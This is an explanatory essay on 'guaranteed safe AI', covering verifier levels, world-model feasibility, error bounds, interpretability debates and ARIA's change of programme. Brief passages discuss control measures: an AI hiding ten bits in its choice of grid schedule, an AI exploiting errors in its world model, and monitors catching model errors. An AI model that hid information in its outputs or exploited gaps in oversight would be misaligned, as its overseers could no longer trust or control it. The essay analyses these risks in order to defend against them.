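Even with a perfect model, someone has to calculate the risk, and the usual inference methods only estimate it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough tests, ending with automated searches that use the AI system's internals to look for ways to make it fail. Level 6 is probabilistic inference that would cover every possibility if it ran forever, and level 7 adds a search for likely failures. Level 8 adds a formula for how much the verifier has covered after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 gives a proof short enough for people to read and check.

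"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" sets level 8 as the minimum for strong guarantees. Standard sequential Monte Carlo is at level 6. The paper's formal definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser and includes guarantees that hold only in the limit, so a system could meet the definition without reaching level 8.

The difference between an estimate and a bound matters whenever the calculation is too large to finish. Suppose the robot works in a building with 40 corridors, and an inference method estimates the collision risk at 0.0023. The limit is 0.005, but the operator can't tell from the estimate alone whether its error is 0.0001 or 0.01. Suppose instead that a verifier has worked through cases that make up 99.8% of the probability, and the collisions among them have a total probability of 0.0023. Even if every remaining case ended in a collision, the risk would be at most 0.0043. That is below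 the limit, so the operator can stop the calculation there.

Dalrymple's list of certificates includes the barrier certificate, which is for systems that act over long periods. In one common form, it is a function that gives every state of the world a danger score. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and from any state the average score at the next step is no higher than the current score. If the starting score is 0.002, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.002, because a higher chance of reaching a score of at least 1 would require an average score above the starting one. Finding such a function can be very hard, but a checker only has to confirm that these three properties hold in every state, including states that no simulation has visited.

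A probabilistic program can serve as the model for either kind of calculation, but bounds are hard to find for large programs that mix continuous motion, random events and neural networks. In 2024, Dalrymple still listed a proof system for such bounds among the programme's open questions.

### When one probability is not enough

The corridor calculation also assumes that somebody knows the prior. Suppose the building has just opened and the operator can justify only a range of 0.05 to 0.4 for the probability that the corridor is occupied. This is Knightian uncertainty, and the model now contains a set of distributions instead of one.

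| Prior chance of a person | Chance after a silent reading | Collision risk | Within the limit of 0.005? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0055 | 0.0011 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.0116 | 0.0023 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.0656 | 0.013 | No |

A guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set. In this example the risk rises with the prior, so the verifier needs to check only the highest prior, 0.4. The risk would stay within the limit only for priors up to about 0.196, so the robot must wait.

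Putting a probability distribution over the prior itself doesn't avoid the problem, because for a single entry this has exactly the same effect as using the distribution's average. Spreading belief evenly from 0.05 to 0.4 gives an average of 0.225 and a risk of 0.0059, which fails. Leaning towards the lower end, with an average of 0.15, gives a risk of 0.0036, which passes. The operator has no evidence for choosing between the two distributions, yet the choice decides whether the robot moves. Dalrymple makes the general point that some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability distribution, not even a uniform one.

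An accurate, readable model of a person may be out of reach, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model list a range of things the person might do, and that the specification be required to hold for each of them. This keeps the model simple enough to audit but makes the analysis more cautious.

A second silent reading lowers the worst-case risk to about 0.0015 if the two readings are independent. With a 2% chance that something is blocking the sensor, the risk is 0.0043, which still passes. With a 5% chance, it is 0.0084, and the robot has to wait again. But if no upper limit below 1 can be defended for the prior, the worst-case risk stays at 0.2 however often the sensor is silent, and the robot never enters the corridor.

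## Whether accurate and readable world models can be built

The claims in a useful world model have to be cautious enough to be true but definite enough to let the AI system act. A guarantee that keeps a robot out of a corridor forever, for example, is true but useless. Critics doubt that anyone can build a model that meets both requirements outside a few well-understood domains.

### Models of bodies and people

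Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, notes that proofs apply to systems of symbols with fully stated rules. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that software bugs would not make the lander fail. The proof did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

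Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The starting state would also be hard to measure, since a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. With misinformation from a chatbot, the modeller would not know whose mind to model, because the chatbot's answer might end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger.

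Much of this is an argument against exact prediction, which guaranteed safe AI does not need. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 is accurate if the temperature stays below 50, even though it gives no exact value. Ammann wants models that allow for everything that can happen, and perhaps for some things that can't. To rule out infection by a virus, for example, one would compare every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model their contact within a tiny patch of membrane. If none of the viral proteins can help the virus enter a cell, it can't infect anyone. Because this test is cautious, it would also block some useful gene therapies.

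This is a far smaller problem than simulating a body, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA. Each route needs its own check, and a proof can't reveal a route that nobody listed. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that biologists don't know enough to list every route. Hatfield-Dodds says the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

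Dalrymple and colleagues propose both DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and an AI agent that bounds the risk of harmful applications for any given sequence. One commenter on Dickson's post called it a straw man, on the grounds that the proposals are for something narrower, such as the synthesisers. Dickson's objection is strong against the agent but weak against the synthesisers, which need little more than a list of forbidden sequences and a way to recognise them.

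Ammann accepts many of these limits, and thinks the approach suits domains that have a solid science and are not dominated by chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Ammann thinks it does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Averaging over millions of households lets a grid model forecast demand without predicting what any one household will do, but it can't help a model predict what one person in a corridor will do.

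But Ammann also wants to use the approach on AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and a commenter asked how anyone could write a cautious model of that. Ammann's post contains a partial answer, which is to restrict what the AI can communicate. If a proof shows that the AI's solution is the only correct one, the AI can only deliver it or decline, so it has at most one bit of information with which to influence anybody. Few practical tasks have only one correct answer, however, and an AI that chooses among 1,024 acceptable grid schedules could hide ten bits in its choice. For such tasks, Ammann suggests limiting the number of bits instead.

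### Does a dangerous AI imply a predictable world?

Dalrymple and colleagues also respond more generally to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the worst scenarios involve an AI carrying out complicated plans very reliably, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, people can build a sufficiently accurate model of it.

This argument is only partly convincing. A verifier has to bound the harm from every plan the AI might follow, while an AI pursuing a harmful goal needs only one plan that works and can correct its course. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can read, in which case an accurate model exists but no auditor can use it.

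Their other general answer is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and it matters for regulators, who can dispute an assumption only if they can find it. Hatfield-Dodds objects that making the beliefs explicit doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list the threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

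Testing a self-driving car in a real city doesn't require a model of how pedestrians behave, an advantage that the 2024 paper doesn't discuss. Testers still have to assume that tomorrow's streets will resemble today's. Building a world model requires more assumptions, but it makes it possible to reason about streets where no car has been tested.

### What the error formula demands

Dalrymple and colleagues add that a world model should include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee is weaker where the model is unreliable. The table shows the value of their formula, (1 − ε)ⁿ, over 1,000 steps for three values of ε. The last column gives the number of steps without a model error that would support each ε with 95% confidence, using the same statistical rule as for safety tests.

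| Chance of a model error per step | Assurance over 1,000 steps | Error-free steps needed as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | about 3 million |

Three million steps take about five weeks if each lasts one second, which is practical, but more than 340 years if each lasts an hour. Watching many similar systems at once could collect the data faster, but this works better for lifts than for national power grids.

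Auditors also have to recognise a model's errors, which is easier with Ammann's cautious ranges than with precise probabilities. If a model's range puts the temperature below 50, a thermometer reading of 52 shows that the model is wrong. But auditors would need many repetitions to check a 1% probability, because the event can occur once even if the probability is correct.

A more serious difficulty is that the evidence comes from before the AI system started to act. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, and that developers should assume it will. An AI that searches hard for good results may even favor cases where the model is wrong, because its search will find bad plans that the model mistakenly rates as good.

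Most of the risk can come from the chance that ε has been underestimated. If auditors are 99% confident that ε is one in a million, but see a 1% chance that they have missed something that makes it one in 100, the assurance over 1,000 steps drops from 99.9% to 98.9%. Lowering the one-in-a-million estimate to one in a billion would raise the assurance only to 99.0%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from what the auditors may have missed.

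Commenters disagreed about whether ε could come from theory instead. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied to Dickson that physicists already know all the laws behind everyday phenomena and that engineers can design systems to be provably safe. Another commenter answered that people build most higher-level models from measurements, and argued that even an expert in quantum field theory who had never seen water freeze could not predict the details of how it freezes under pressure. Ammann's own example of a useful simplification also supports the commenter's view. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber on the bat. The robot could beat most people, but Ammann notes that nobody had certified a limit on the simulation's error.

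The formula overstates the risk because it counts every model error as a safety failure, and many errors are harmless. Developers can also shorten the period that a proof has to cover. With ε at 0.001, the assurance over ten steps is 99%. But over a hundred such periods in a row, it is again 37%, unless something catches the errors in between. If a monitor and a backup controller dealt with 99 of every 100 model errors before they did harm, the assurance over all 1,000 steps would be about 99%.

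Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and was offered co-authorship, commented on Ammann's post that monitoring would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. That seems hasty, because the guarantee applies only if the model is accurate, and the monitor tests whether it is. But the figure of 99 in 100 would have to come from experience, so the final number still depends partly on the kind of testing that guaranteed safe AI was supposed to improve on.

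### Whether large models stay readable

A world model must be accurate, and people must also be able to audit it. The corridor program is easy to read, but this may be because it is small and has helpful names.

A 2022 post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that logical and probabilistic models seem readable mostly because of the names given to their variables. Its example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and a garden sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and slippery. If one replaces every label with a random string, the mathematics stays the same but the diagram becomes baffling. Likewise, if `person` in the corridor program were renamed `x7`, the program would still return 0.012 after a silent reading, but an auditor would no longer know what had that probability. To understand a model, one has to connect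 its parts to things in the world, and the post holds that this is as hard for a variable labelled "tree" as for a neuron that seems to respond to trees.

The post adds that neural networks at least look as opaque as they are, whereas a label can give false confidence. In the likelihood-hacking experiments, for example, programs contained an illegitimate score bonus labelled "regularisation".

Tan Zhi-Xuan, another co-author of the 2024 paper, whose homepage lists Mansinghka and Tenenbaum as doctoral advisers, defended symbolic models in the comments. Tan distinguishes readable names from readable structure. In most systems that learn probabilistic programs, people choose the building blocks, so the structure has a meaning even if the names don't. For example, a reader can tell whether a learned time-series program contains a trend or a repeating cycle. Tan also expects language models to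 help with the names, since researchers already use them to make obscure code clearer.

Tan cites the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for producing images, and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator as evidence that large symbolic models can work. Perhaps no single person understands all of any one of these systems, but people built them and can inspect their parts. Tan grants that learning such models automatically is "only in its infancy" and that readable models may be less capable in areas such as low-level vision.

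Steve Byrnes, replying to Tan, accepted that small learned programs can be readable but asked what happens when researchers scale them up. A program that modelled the whole world would have to include the usual colour of tyres, rules about what to wear after Labor Day, and hunches about which inequality to try in a mathematics problem. Byrnes expects such a model to have millions, billions or trillions of parts, and it might be unreadable even if it had fewer parts than a neural network. Byrnes also doubts that anyone could automatically find English labels for a great physicist's intuitions.

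Rough arithmetic supports the worry. An auditor who checks one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about eight years for a million lines, and over 8,000 years for a billion. Teams can divide the work and AI systems can flag suspicious passages, but people would then check most of the model only through samples and summaries.

Byrnes's argument is about models good enough for artificial general intelligence, but most world models for guaranteed safe AI could be far smaller. Dalrymple and colleagues require only that a world model cover what matters for the specification. They compare the short rules of chess with the knowledge needed to play it well. Likewise, a grid controller could be a very large neural network that engineers check against a much smaller model of lines, generators and demand. The comparison is less reassuring for an AI system that does many kinds of work among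 people, because nobody has a short set of rules for such work. The 2024 paper notes that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

The notation has some benefit for a model of any size. Another commenter pointed out that if researchers found that a neural network was doing Bayesian inference on a huge diagram, they would consider this great progress in understanding the network, even if the diagram remained obscure. With a probabilistic program, researchers know from the start that it works this way. An auditor still has to work out what the parts mean, but already knows how the system combines them.

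### ARIA's change of direction

Even if good world models are possible, they may arrive too late or cost too much. Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million in funding, had planned to give the £18 million for its cancelled machine-learning area to one non-profit organisation. That area reached only its first phase, in which up to five teams had three and a half months to write full proposals.

Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the programme wanted to develop would soon appear without its help. He had come to think that he would more likely than not select none of the applicants. When he told ARIA's chief technology officer this, the officer suggested stopping immediately.

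This was a judgement about how best to spend £18 million. It did not follow a failed attempt to build a large world model, but the programme had not shown that one could be built either. The interview describes conviction in the vision as "unchanged". As of November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. He gave shorter timelines as one reason, since software projects show results sooner than physical ones.

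According to Ammann's 2026 thesis, the new direction was also a response to the fading prospect of international agreement on gatekeepers. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems whose developers use it. Secure software also helps against an AI whose developer ignored every safety rule, so it is a sensible goal when agreement is doubtful.

The first thesis had cited both of Mansinghka's papers under the cancelled area. The 2026 thesis cites none of his work and does not mention probabilistic programming by name, but it keeps most of the ideas that made his field relevant. Ammann wants a common foundation that can support many modelling languages, including probabilistic graphical models, and express both ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty. People could still write probabilistic programs on that foundation.

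The new plan relies more on AI systems that the programme doesn't control. It expects general frontier models to do much of the modelling, and their developers have no reason to stop at the limit of roughly human ability that Dalrymple set in 2024. One of the open questions Ammann lists is how far the benefits depend on these models being aligned and reliable.

Ammann also suggests that verification of climate, epidemic and economic models may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. A consistency check could show that two parts of an epidemic model make contradictory assumptions about how people mix, but not that either assumption is true, so it would not support a limit on real-world harm.

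### Proofs about code

In 2024, Omohundro predicted that AI systems would soon produce verified software quickly and cheaply. Dickson agreed that AI would probably help with proofs, but saw little evidence that it would help as much with modelling.

Verified software can be very secure. According to Ammann's 2026 thesis, seL4, the verified core of an operating system, held up when experts attacked it on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But proving software correct took a great deal of human labour, and the effort scaled poorly as systems grew. AI may reduce that labour. In a reply to critics, Ammann notes that success rates on miniF2F, a theorem-proving benchmark, rose from 26% to 63% in a year. Frontier models have since improved faster than the programme expected.

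Better proving helps less with world models than with software. A program is already written in a formal language, and its code determines what it does if the compiler and chip work properly, but no comparable text determines what a hospital, a virus or a crowd will do.

Even within software, some kinds of safety are much harder to prove than others. A commenter replying to Omohundro compared proving that a program resists attack with proving that it won't damage anything else. The first proof can work from the program and a description of the attacker, but the second would also require a model of every other system the program might reach, including an old database server with an undiscovered bug. Guaranteed safe AI in its ambitious form needs the second kind of proof, because it aims to bound what an AI system does to the world.

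ARIA's current funding call is for software that resists attack. Teams work in eight-week cycles to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs, and a separate red team then attacks each verified system.

Outside software, finding out how things work is still slow. A team the programme funded to model pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models. AI systems may help write and check such models, but somebody still has to learn how suppliers and warehouses behave when a delivery fails, and notice when that behaviour changes.
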